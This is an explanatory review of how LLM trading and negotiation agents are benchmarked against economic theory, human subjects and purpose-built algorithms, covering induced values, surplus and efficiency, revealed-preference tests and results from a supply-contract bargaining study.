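# How LLM agents in markets compare with people, economic theory and purpose-built algorithms, and how to measure the gap

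## How a market tests a decision-maker, and what counts as a gap

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software that turns its output into offers, orders or payments without a person approving each one. In a market, the agent acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. The principal gives instructions in ordinary language, such as to buy 400 pallets at no more than $9 each. The agent reads the other side's latest message or the current prices, makes a move, and repeats this until it reaches a deal or gives up.

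Such agents already trade for real principals. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article from July, lists the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as doing the same at scale, on binding terms. In retail investing, the brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September, as Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported. Shopping followed on October 21, when Walmart announced tools that let customers' own agents search its stores and complete purchases. Customers can set a spending limit or insist on approving each transaction, according to KSL's *Walmart launches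 tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. (A customer who insists on approval has an assistant, and not quite an agent in the sense used here.)

Access far exceeds use, at least in shopping. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. The agents' orders equaled about 0.05% of that earlier total.

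### Private values and the problem of keeping score

To judge whether an agent decided well, an observer has to know what a good decision would have been, and in most real markets the observer does not. Suppose an agent buys a used car for $9,000. It did very well if its principal would have paid $12,000, and badly if the car was worth only $8,500 to the principal. The record of the sale is the same in both cases because it does not show the buyer's value, which is the most the buyer would willingly pay. Buyers have good reason to keep their values private, and sellers likewise keep private their costs, the least they would accept.

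If both numbers were known, the arithmetic would be easy. Surplus is the gain from trade: the value a trader ends with minus the value it began with. A buyer with value *v* who pays price *p* gains *v* − *p*, and a seller with cost *c* gains *p* − *c*. Add the two and the price cancels:

(*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c*

The total surplus depends on who trades with whom, and the price divides it between the two sides. Efficiency is the realized total surplus as a share of the largest total possible.

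Vernon Smith, an American economist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, got around the secrecy by handing out the values himself. In his laboratory markets each buyer received a number on a card, and the experimenter paid the buyer the difference between that number and the price the buyer managed to negotiate. Sellers received cards with costs and kept the price minus the cost. The good itself did not exist. A buyer whose card read 10 had a reason to pay anything up to 10 and no reason to pay more, whatever the buyer's own tastes, which no experimenter can observe. Smith called these induced values, and Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind them. Because the experimenter wrote all the cards, the experimenter can compute the best possible outcome, which no trader in the room has the information to do. (The traders tended to land close to the theoretical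 price anyway, much to Smith's surprise, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the award recounts.)

The method assumes that people prefer more of the reward to less, and Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, describes where this assumption can fail. Trading takes effort, so a participant may pass up a deal that would earn only a cent or two. To compensate for this effort, experimenters usually pay participants a small commission on every trade, which was five cents in two of the experiments he described. People also care about what others earn, out of fairness or envy, so experimenters usually tell each participant only their own payoffs.

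LLM agents raise a different difficulty, because a model has no use for the money. Researchers write the values into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and tell the agent how the game is scored. Smith thought a similar procedure with people, in which participants act as if the profits were real, could be informative. But he expected the results to depend more on the particular experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. Experiments on LLM agents are in effect all of this kind, so his warning matters when a result rests on one prompt.

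*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, LLM agents and Bayesian agents in a game where groups of three trade colored chips. Every player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player drew a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. If blue chips are worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, each blue chip that moves from the first player to the second creates $0.70 of surplus. The 216 human participants each played two games and received their gains from one of them in dollars. The LLM and Bayesian agents played from the same starting positions as the people. The Bayesian agents are programs that hold probabilities over what others value, update them from observed behavior and pick the offer with the best expected gain. For every game,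 the researchers computed a ceiling, the highest total value that any reallocation of the chips could reach without leaving a player worse off than at the start.

### A market with six traders

A smaller market can show what these measures detect. Three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 5. Three sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 2, 4 and 7.

The best outcome comes from ranking buyers from highest value to lowest and sellers from lowest cost to highest, then pairing them in that order for as long as the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The first pair has a value of 10 and a cost of 2, so trading gains them 8. The second has a value of 8 and a cost of 4, which adds 4. The last pair should not trade, because the seller's cost of 7 exceeds the buyer's value of 5. The best outcome is therefore two trades with a total gain of 12.

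Now let the traders meet in a less fortunate order.

| | Who trades (value with cost) | Surplus per trade | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matching | 10 with 2, 8 with 4 | 8, 4 | 12 | 100% |
| Three trades | 10 with 7, 8 with 4, 5 with 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 83% |

The three trades, at prices of 8.50, 6 and 3.50, give all six traders a profit, while the best matching leaves two of them with nothing. An observer who counted deals or satisfied customers would prefer the three trades. But including the third buyer and third seller adds 5 to the value of the goods consumed and 7 to the cost of producing them, so the total gain is 2 lower than under the best matching.

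Economists call these two traders extramarginal, meaning that they don't trade in the best outcome. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, name two ways a market can fall short of full efficiency: traders leave profitable deals undone, or extramarginal traders trade. In their example, one seller has a cost of $7 and two buyers value the unit at $19 and $13. If the seller trades with the second buyer, the trade makes $6 of the $12 available, an efficiency of 50%. Resale would fix this, because the $13 buyer could sell to the $19 buyer. It would also fix the six-trader market. The seller whose cost is 7 could buy the unit held by the buyer who values it at 5, for a price of 6, and deliver that unit instead of producing one. But resale is often impractical, especially for services and perishable goods, and then the first round of matching is final.

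### Equilibrium, and why the maximum is not always the right target

Suppose instead that everyone in the six-trader market faces a single price of 6. The buyers at 10 and 8 want to buy, the sellers at 2 and 4 want to sell, and the other two do better by staying out. Supply equals demand, and the result is the best matching. Any price between 5 and 7 would give the same result. This outcome is the simplest case of an equilibrium, which in general is a set of strategies from which no trader can gain by changing only its own.

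When two parties bargain in private, the equilibrium surplus can be lower than the maximum possible. Suppose a seller with a cost of 4 faces one buyer, whose value is either 10 or 5 with equal chance, and names a single price that the buyer can take or leave. A price just under 5 always sells and earns about 1. A price just under 10 sells half the time and earns about 6 per sale, or about 3 on average. A seller who cares only about profit therefore asks for nearly 10, and no trade happens when the buyer's value is 5, although both could have gained from one. Even though the seller has made no mistake, average surplus is 3 out of a possible 3.5, or 86%.

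Theory therefore gives two benchmarks: the most that the traders could have gained together, and the most that self-interested traders with limited information should be expected to gain. Falling short of the first does not by itself show bad judgment, because, as Qian and colleagues point out, no form of decentralized bargaining with private information can guarantee reaching it. In the chip game, no type of player averaged more than 80% of that maximum. Liang and Xu study a buyer and a seller bargaining over a supply contract. They compute both the maximum and the equilibrium, and compare LLM agents with each.

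### Three kinds of gap

The six traders help distinguish three things people may mean when they say that LLM agents do worse than some standard or differ from it.

One kind of gap is lost value. If human traders create a total value of 12 and LLM agents create 10, the agents have lost 2 that no one receives. In longer negotiations, delay can also lose value if the good or opportunity is worth less with each round.

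Another kind of gap is a different division of the same total value. Suppose the best matching stays the same and only the price changes. At 5.20, the two buyers together gain 7.60 and the two sellers 4.40; at 6.80, the buyers gain 4.40 and the sellers 7.60. Efficiency is 100% in both cases, so an economist who looks only at the total will see no gap, but a principal whose agent settled at the wrong end of the range will. Efficiency can be 100% even with a loss-making contract, a deal that leaves one party worse off than no deal. If a buyer who values the good at 10 pays 11 to a seller whose cost is 2, the trade still creates a surplus of 8, but the seller gains 9 and the buyer loses 1.

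The last kind of gap is easy to miss because the results are the same and only the decisions differ. Suppose two agents each act for the buyer at 10. One opens at 3, is refused twice and closes at 6. The other opens at 6 and the seller accepts. Both earn 4. The first agent would probably earn more than the second against a seller willing to come down to 4.50, but it would earn nothing against a seller who walks away after a low offer. An agent's payoff in one market is therefore a poor guide to its payoff in the next unless one also knows which decisions produced it. Qian and colleagues found a gap of this kind. In the three-color version of their game, LLM agents reached 62% of the ceiling and people 59%, but the LLM agents made cautious offers that other LLM agents mostly accepted, while people made offers closer to an even split and were refused more often.

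The data needed depend on the gap being measured. A researcher can compute the value lost from the induced values and a list of who ended up with what. Measuring how the value was divided also requires the prices. Differences in decisions show up only in process measures, which describe how an agent decides, such as the terms it offers and the chances it misses. These measures require a record of every offer, including those that did not lead to a deal. A company that keeps only its signed contracts lacks most of that record.

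### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about which benchmark these gaps should be measured against. Some would judge agents against economic theory, because an agent's job is to advance its principal's interests and theory can specify what would advance them. Others prefer to compare agents with people, who did this work before and will often be on the other side of the deal. There is also a case for comparing them with purpose-built algorithms such as the Bayesian agent, since a firm that gives a task to a general-purpose model could have used software made for that task. And some want to see real transactions, with goods and money that somebody cares about, as in Project Deal, a marketplace in which the AI company Anthropic let agents trade its employees' own belongings.

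These views about what matters most are compatible, and many researchers combine benchmarks. The chip game includes people, Bayesian agents and a theoretical ceiling in one design. Liang and Xu put theory first but regard experiments with people as answering complementary questions. A preference for real transactions is also compatible with laboratory work. Smith held that laboratory findings carry over to other settings where similar conditions hold, and he asked anyone who called an experiment unrealistic for field data showing that behavior differs in the field. LLM agents now place real orders, so someone could collect such data.

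The views part company on four questions:

1. Do equal payoffs mean equal decision-making? If earnings are all that counts, 62% and 59% are a tie. Anyone who expects the agent to face other opponents next month will want to know about the offers.
2. Do sensible agents make a well-behaved market? Six traders who each made a profit still left 2 on the table, and it is an open matter whether better individual decisions would have helped or whether the rules of the market did the harm.
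3. Does a measured gap belong to the model or to the test? The same model may bargain differently under another prompt, or when it can send only numbers and no words.
4. What does a gap in an experiment say about the risk of deployment, where the stakes are real, the values are private again, and a firm may have put spending limits or a human sign-off between the agent and the money?

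## The case for judging agents against economic theory

A firm that delegates purchasing to an LLM agent wants to buy goods on good terms. It cares whether the agent haggles like a purchasing manager only where the manager's habits made money. People who would judge agents against economic theory start from this point. For Liang and Xu, what matters about delegated negotiators is "whether they advance their principals' economic interests". People sometimes reject a profitable offer because it seems unfair. An agent that did the same would match the human data but cost its principal money.

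Theory also provides a fixed standard. Economists who agree on the goal and the rules of a game can compute the same answer, whereas the average score of human participants depends on who takes part.

Judging an agent is difficult because principals rarely write down their goals in full. Economists who do not know an agent's goal can still check whether its choices are consistent, because contradictory choices cannot all serve the same goal. They can also assign the goal themselves, as Smith did with his cards, then work out what a self-interested trader would do and compare the agent's results with that.

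### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose an agent buys the same two goods in two markets, spending a total of 10 in each market. In the first, the prices are 2 and 1, and the agent buys 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second, or (4, 2). In the second, the prices are 1 and 2, and it buys (2, 4).

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
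| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

In the first market, the agent could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left over, so it must prefer (4, 2). Its choice in the second market implies the opposite, so no single ranking of the two bundles explains both purchases.

A go-between who noticed this could profit from it through what economists call a money pump. The go-between buys (2, 4) in the first market for 8 and sells it to the agent in the second for 10, then buys (4, 2) in the second market for 8 and sells it to the agent in the first for 10. The agent spends 20 and gets exactly what it chose, and the go-between keeps 4 of the 20.

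The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of purchases. An agent reveals that it prefers bundle A to bundle B when it buys A even though B would have cost no more. If it also reveals that it prefers B to C, A ranks above C. GARP holds if the agent never buys a bundle when a higher-ranked one would have cost less.

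In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all of them maximize the same well-behaved utility function. (A utility function gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the agent likes better. A well-behaved one is continuous and concave and rises with quantity.) Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses this equivalence to argue for testing AI systems with GARP. Purchases that satisfy GARP would also pass any other test, on the same data, of whether they maximize a utility function. A researcher can also generate as many shopping problems as the computing budget allows, because scoring the choices requires no answer key or human grader.

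An agent either passes or fails GARP, and one contradiction in hundreds of purchases is enough to fail. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) grades the failure on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute it, the researcher counts a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent, then finds the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the agent spent 10 each time and the rejected bundle would have cost 8. At *e* = 0.9 the limit is 9, and both bundles cost less than that, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8 the limit is 8, and neither bundle costs less than that. An agent that likes the two equally could then have made both purchases, so the CCEI is 0.8.

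People usually take that score to mean that the agent could have done as well with 20% less money. Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has questioned common readings of the index, and also points out a technical flaw. The CCEI can equal 1 even though the agent's choices violate GARP, if a bundle the agent rejected cost exactly what it spent. Drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

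### What models score

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The model is now outdated, but later studies still use the design. In each run, the model made 25 decisions about how to split 100 points between two goods, at prices that changed at random. The researchers did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

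| The two goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today, money in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself, money for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat, tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 had a higher average CCEI than people in all four areas, and in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs it had no violation at all. The lead did not survive small changes to the task. In the reworded version Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which leaves the budget exactly as it was, and in the last column they let the model pick from a list. People's scores fell too, but by less. (Sensitivity to wording troubles most experiments of this kind and not only this one.)

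How impressive a score of 0.998 is depends on how easily a random chooser could get it. Suppose an agent picks a random point on each budget line in the two markets above. It contradicts itself only if it buys more than 3⅓ units of the more expensive good both times. The chance of that is one third in each market and one ninth overall, so a test made of those two purchases would pass 89% of random choosers, which means it has little statistical power. More purchases at more varied prices raise the power quickly. With the 25 decisions that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, which gave doctors a test of this type, simulated 25,000 random choosers and found an average CCEI of 0.60. GPT-3.5 and people both scored far above that average, and the difference between them was small, at most 0.036.

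An agent can also get a high score by following a simple rule. One that always puts 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, because that is how a buyer whose utility is the product of the two quantities would spend. GPT-3.5 did somewhat more, since the preferences researchers estimated from its choices imply that it shifted spending toward the cheaper good. But passing GARP is no evidence that an agent reasons. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applied the test to worms choosing what to eat, and states that a pass neither presupposes reasoning nor establishes it. A principal need not care whether the agent reasons, as long as its purchases are good.

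*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models and compared them with the human participants from the 2023 study. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000 and beat the human average on both tasks. The small model Qwen2.5-7B matched people on risk, at 0.980, and beat them on sharing. Llama-3.1-8B, also small, scored 0.953 on risk, significantly below people. Both small models scored lower when asked for all 25 decisions in a single reply, and also when given a list to choose from instead of answering freely. So even on the simplest version of the test, not all LLMs are more consistent than people.

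In tests of other kinds of choice, the order in which models rank options is more stable than the strength of their preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, described by expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies), and had them answer with a single letter. Every model respected dominance, favoring a portfolio with a higher expected return and less risk, and preferences were rarely circular. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others should have made no difference, but it changed the odds between the first two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Models mostly kept the same order of preference, and a change in strength alters their actual choices only when two options are close.

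*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the claim about order. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices, among countries or policies for example, predicted about 94% of its other choices, on average over seven recent models. LLMs are less consistent about amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had LLMs estimate what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, then $10 should make that person indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. This failing is more serious for a negotiator, because a buyer's agent has to know that its principal would pay $10 and not $11, and reliably ranking the good above a worse one is little help with that.

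### Consistent in the service of what?

Suppose a buyer's agent always accepts the seller's asking price, up to its budget. Its choices are consistent because they all serve one goal, maximizing the seller's profit. GARP would not flag this agent, because it tests whether the choices fit some goal and places almost no restriction on what that goal is.

Published results include milder cases. In the sharing task, Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each chooser put on its own payment relative to the stranger's. The weight was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5, which therefore valued the two payments almost equally. GPT-3.5's choices were also highly consistent, with a CCEI of 0.997. A principal who had used it to earn money would have seen about half the points go to someone else.

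Attitudes to risk raise the same problem. Buchanan and Foster summarize each model's attitude in one number, β, by fitting the formula

value = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where *μ* is the expected return in percent and *σ* the standard deviation. A higher β means more dislike of risk. All twelve models disliked risk, but β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Let a client choose between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives the riskier portfolio the higher value when β is below about 0.0046, so Qwen's estimated attitude favors the risky one and Ministral's the safe one. Neither choice is a mistake. Each would be right for some client, and the client in question may never have learned that the choice of model settled the matter. The researchers also showed that a principal can fix this, at least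 in a model whose weights are open to change: they trained chosen values of β into one, and its choices then matched the targets closely. Somebody still has to know what the target should be.

Andrews concedes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while its beliefs and its utility function are both "terrible", so consistency tests can only complement other kinds of evaluation. The essay cites 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms for choice under risk, sometimes while pursuing unappealing goals.

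### A negotiation with a computable answer

Liang and Xu could check whether their agents served the right goal because they had assigned it. Their buyer is a retailer who sells a product at 60 a unit, which the seller makes for 30. The two negotiate a single contract that states a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Consumer demand is uncertain and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of either 80 or 40. The retailer knows which mean applies, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

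The payment *T* cancels out of the total, as the price did in the six-trader market, so the largest possible surplus depends only on *q*. An extra unit costs 30 to make and brings in 60 if a customer buys it, so it is worth making as long as the chance of selling it is above one half. On a bell curve, that chance falls to one half at the mean. The best order therefore equals mean demand, which is 80 or 40 units. Average sales are lower than the order because some units go unsold when demand is low, and sales cannot exceed the stock when demand is high. With a standard deviation of 10, the average shortfall is 10/√(2π), or about 3.99 units.

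High demand: 60 × 76.01 − 30 × 80 ≈ 2,161

Low demand: 60 × 36.01 − 30 × 40 ≈ 961

These are the first-best surpluses, the most that the two sides can gain together.

How they should divide it depends on who can better afford to wait. Each side has a discount factor, δ, and a deal in round *t* is worth δ^(*t*−1) times what it would have been worth in round 1. At 0.9 a round's delay costs 10% of the payoff, and at 0.4 it costs 60%. If both sides knew the demand, a retailer who makes the first offer should end up with this share of the surplus:

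(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S)

where B stands for buyer and S for seller. Two patient parties, both at 0.9, split it 53 to 47. Lower the retailer's factor to 0.4 and the retailer's share drops to 16%, since the seller knows that the retailer can hardly bear a refusal.

The retailer's private knowledge complicates this. A retailer with high demand wants to appear to have low demand, because the seller would then ask for less. The right benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best moves available given its beliefs and revises those beliefs by the laws of probability after every move. Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu published a solution in 2015 for negotiations that the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived one for those that the retailer opens. In equilibrium, a retailer who goes first makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. (A very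 impatient retailer with low demand has to order a little less than the ideal 40 to be believed.) When the seller goes first, a high-demand retailer accepts at once, while a low-demand one refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Negotiations should last 1.25 rounds on average.

The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. These were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The core of the study is 2,160 negotiations in self-play, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself. These covered every combination of high or low demand, buyer or seller going first, and four pairs of discount factors. The prompts included the payoff formulas, the odds, both discount factors and a rule against accepting a loss, but no advice on what to offer.

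### Nearly all the value, in twice the time

| | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

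The agents did well when judged by the contracts they signed. They lost 4.6% of the first-best surplus. Ordering the wrong quantity accounted for 2.9 points of that loss, and failed negotiations for another 1.1. High-demand retailers agreed to order 74 units on average, when the best quantity was 80.

The agents did poorly on speed. Flagship models bargained the longest and lost their lead once efficiency was discounted for delay. Qwen3-Max had an efficiency of 98.7% before discounting and 50.8% after it, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that usually settled sooner, started from the same 98.7% and kept 79.3%, the highest. The sellers' opening offers partly explain the delays. In equilibrium, a seller opens with an offer that separates the two kinds of retailer. LLM sellers opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between 80 and 40, which suits neither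 kind, and adjusted from there. With more reasoning before each move, GPT-5.2 shortened its negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and raised its discounted efficiency from 70.7% to 78.5%, but its contracts did not improve.

The loss-making contracts are the most alarming result, and they came from very few models. GPT-4o-mini signed them in 36.2% of its deals, Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, and the third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, in 2.9%. The flagships signed none in 720 negotiations, though their true rate may not be zero. The two models with the highest rates are the only ones of the nine that do not reason before they answer. They are also the oldest, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of model age. Within one family of reasoning models, Qwen3, the rate fell as model size increased, from 5.4% to 1.7% to zero.

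In one of these contracts, a low-demand retailer offered 2,400 for 40 units and noted privately that this left a small profit margin. Even if all 40 sold at 60, the retailer would only have broken even. With expected sales of 36, its expected loss was 239. The contract still had an efficiency of 100% because the order was for the right quantity.

### Who gets the surplus

The buyer's share of the surplus in self-play varied a good deal by provider, as the table shows. The equilibrium share, averaged over the same conditions, is about 45%.

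| | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the seller kept 9% of the surplus. In self-play, such a result could come from a strong buyer or a weak seller, so Liang and Xu also had the three flagship models negotiate with one another. Qwen3-Max then kept 27% as a seller, more than in self-play but less than GPT-5.2 (43%) or Gemini-3-Pro (48%). Gemini-3-Pro was also the strongest buyer, with 67%. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 took 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini and gave up only 35% when it sold to it. This pattern did not hold across families, since Qwen3-Max sold badly even though it was also a strong model.

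When agents could exchange only numerical offers, without messages, agreement fell to 96.4% and efficiency to 92.8%. The broad differences between providers remained. In GPT-4o-mini's self-play, the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64%, but five of the nine models showed no detectable change.

Theory's main prediction about division concerns patience, and here the agents moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

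| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share, LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors (patience, model tier, type of demand and who goes first) explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share between negotiations, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The analysis did not include the provider as a factor. The agents also responded sensibly to information about demand. When the researchers raised the seller's stated odds of facing a high-demand retailer from 30% to 70%, the buyer's share fell from 44% to 37%, as it should when a seller has reason to hold out for more. Alibaba's models did not respond to the change.

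Since patience is just a number in the prompt, a principal can misstate it. Liang and Xu tested this by varying the discount factor in the prompt while scoring the results at the principal's real one. When the real factor was 0.9, all nine models earned most as sellers, on average, with 0.9 in the prompt. But five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt understated their principals' patience. GPT-5-mini gained 234 a deal that way. Under the equilibrium formula, understating patience should have hurt buyers, because a buyer's share rises with its patience. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with an overstated 0.9. The sizes of these gains may be inflated, since the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and the best of three noisy averages tends to be too high. The other side's prompt also included the stated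 number, so the experiment tests what happens when a principal announces its patience, which real principals seldom do.

### Where the equilibrium is a poor guide

The headline loss from delay, a drop from 95.4% to 66.2%, depends entirely on the discount factors the researchers chose. Suppose a firm pays 10% a year for its capital and each round of bargaining takes a minute. Two extra rounds on a contract worth 2,161 would then cost it less than a tenth of a cent. Even if each round had to wait a day for approval, the cost would be a little over a dollar. A factor of 0.9 makes more sense as a 10% risk, each round, that the talks collapse, and a firm whose suppliers walk away less often than that should give more weight to the undiscounted column. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. The choice of column also changes which model a firm should buy, as the results for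 Qwen3-Max show.

However, the agents' instructions stated that delay was expensive, and an agent that ignores a cost its principal has stated is doing its job badly, whether or not the cost is realistic. When the researchers removed all mention of discounting in a separate run of 540 negotiations, bargaining lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 and efficiency stayed at 95%. So the agents had responded somewhat to the stated cost, though far less than an equilibrium player would.

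That run also exposed a limit of the benchmark. When waiting is free, almost any split of the surplus can be an equilibrium, so the theory gives no unique division to compare the agents' shares with. Commercial systems such as Pactum's normally treat waiting as free because, according to Liang and Xu, they give the agent permitted ranges and fallback rules but no discount factor. Even with discounting, the authors proved only that their solution for buyer-first negotiations is an equilibrium and did not try to prove that it is unique. Both sides in the experiment also knew the seller's cost, the retail price, the odds on demand and each other's patience. A purchasing agent in the field may know none of these about its supplier, and an economist trying to compute the equilibrium would lack them too.

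The deeper objection is that an equilibrium strategy is the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, and the agents in these experiments did not. In equilibrium, the impatient retailer with a discount factor of 0.4 claims 13% of the surplus, but LLM sellers let such retailers have 40%. On a contract worth 2,161, a retailer's agent that followed the theory exactly would give up about 585. Among the flagship models, Gemini-3-Pro took the most from the others, and its share as a buyer averaged 21.5 points above the equilibrium share. It was also the furthest from equilibrium, so an evaluator who scored agents by that distance would have ranked it last.

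A theorist can answer that theory can also be used to compute the best response to a seller who concedes too much, once someone has described how such sellers behave. But that description has to come from observing them, so it will differ for each kind of opponent an agent is likely to meet.

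## The case for judging agents against people

One reason to judge agents against people is that agents both replace people and deal with them. A firm considering delegating a job to an agent wants to know whether it would do the job better than the firm's staff. People also often have good reasons to depart from equilibrium.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so in equilibrium the proposer offers as little as possible. But *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes that human responders often refuse less than roughly 30% of the pot. A proposer keeps $9 if a $1 offer is accepted and $6 if a $4 offer is accepted. If everyone accepts $4 but more than a third of responders refuse $1, the proposer earns more on average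 by offering $4. People who make generous offers may therefore be good at predicting how others will respond.

Another reason to compare LLM agents with people is that people designed market rules for one another, and much of the evidence that these rules work comes from experiments with human traders. If agents respond to the rules differently, a market could work less well even if nobody changes them.

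### Standing in for people, or acting among them

Researchers compare LLM agents with people for two purposes, and the same result can be good for one and bad for the other. Some social scientists want a cheap substitute for human subjects. A good substitute makes the same mistakes as people, about as often, and varies as much between runs as people vary among themselves. A firm wants an agent that does its job well, so it doesn't want the agent to copy people's mistakes.

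Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models for both purposes, using records of people who had played economic games online and answered personality surveys. When the leading general-purpose models predicted what people would do, the standard deviation of their predictions was only 53% to 70% of that in the human data. Centaur-70B, a model that researchers had trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%. The models also had to play a guessing game for themselves, against recorded human players. Here Centaur won only 4% of its sessions, while Claude Opus 5, which had the narrowest spread of the models compared, won 16%. So the model that best reproduced human variety was one of the worst players. (Training on human data does not always have this effect. OSim-8B, which learned from conversations and role-play, won 14%.)

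Many experiments do not say clearly which purpose they serve, and the number-guessing games are a good example.

### Guessing what others will guess

In a guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, but hardly anyone in a real group goes that far. In an experiment Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' guesses averaged 36.7.

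Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had run with people, and collected 50 answers per model for each version. The models mostly chose lower numbers than people had, which the authors interpret as more sophisticated play. A press release, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further: the models often play "too smart" and lose. The published averages allow a check, because multiplying the human average by one half or two thirds gives the number that would have won. (The agent's own guess changes this only slightly.)

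| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

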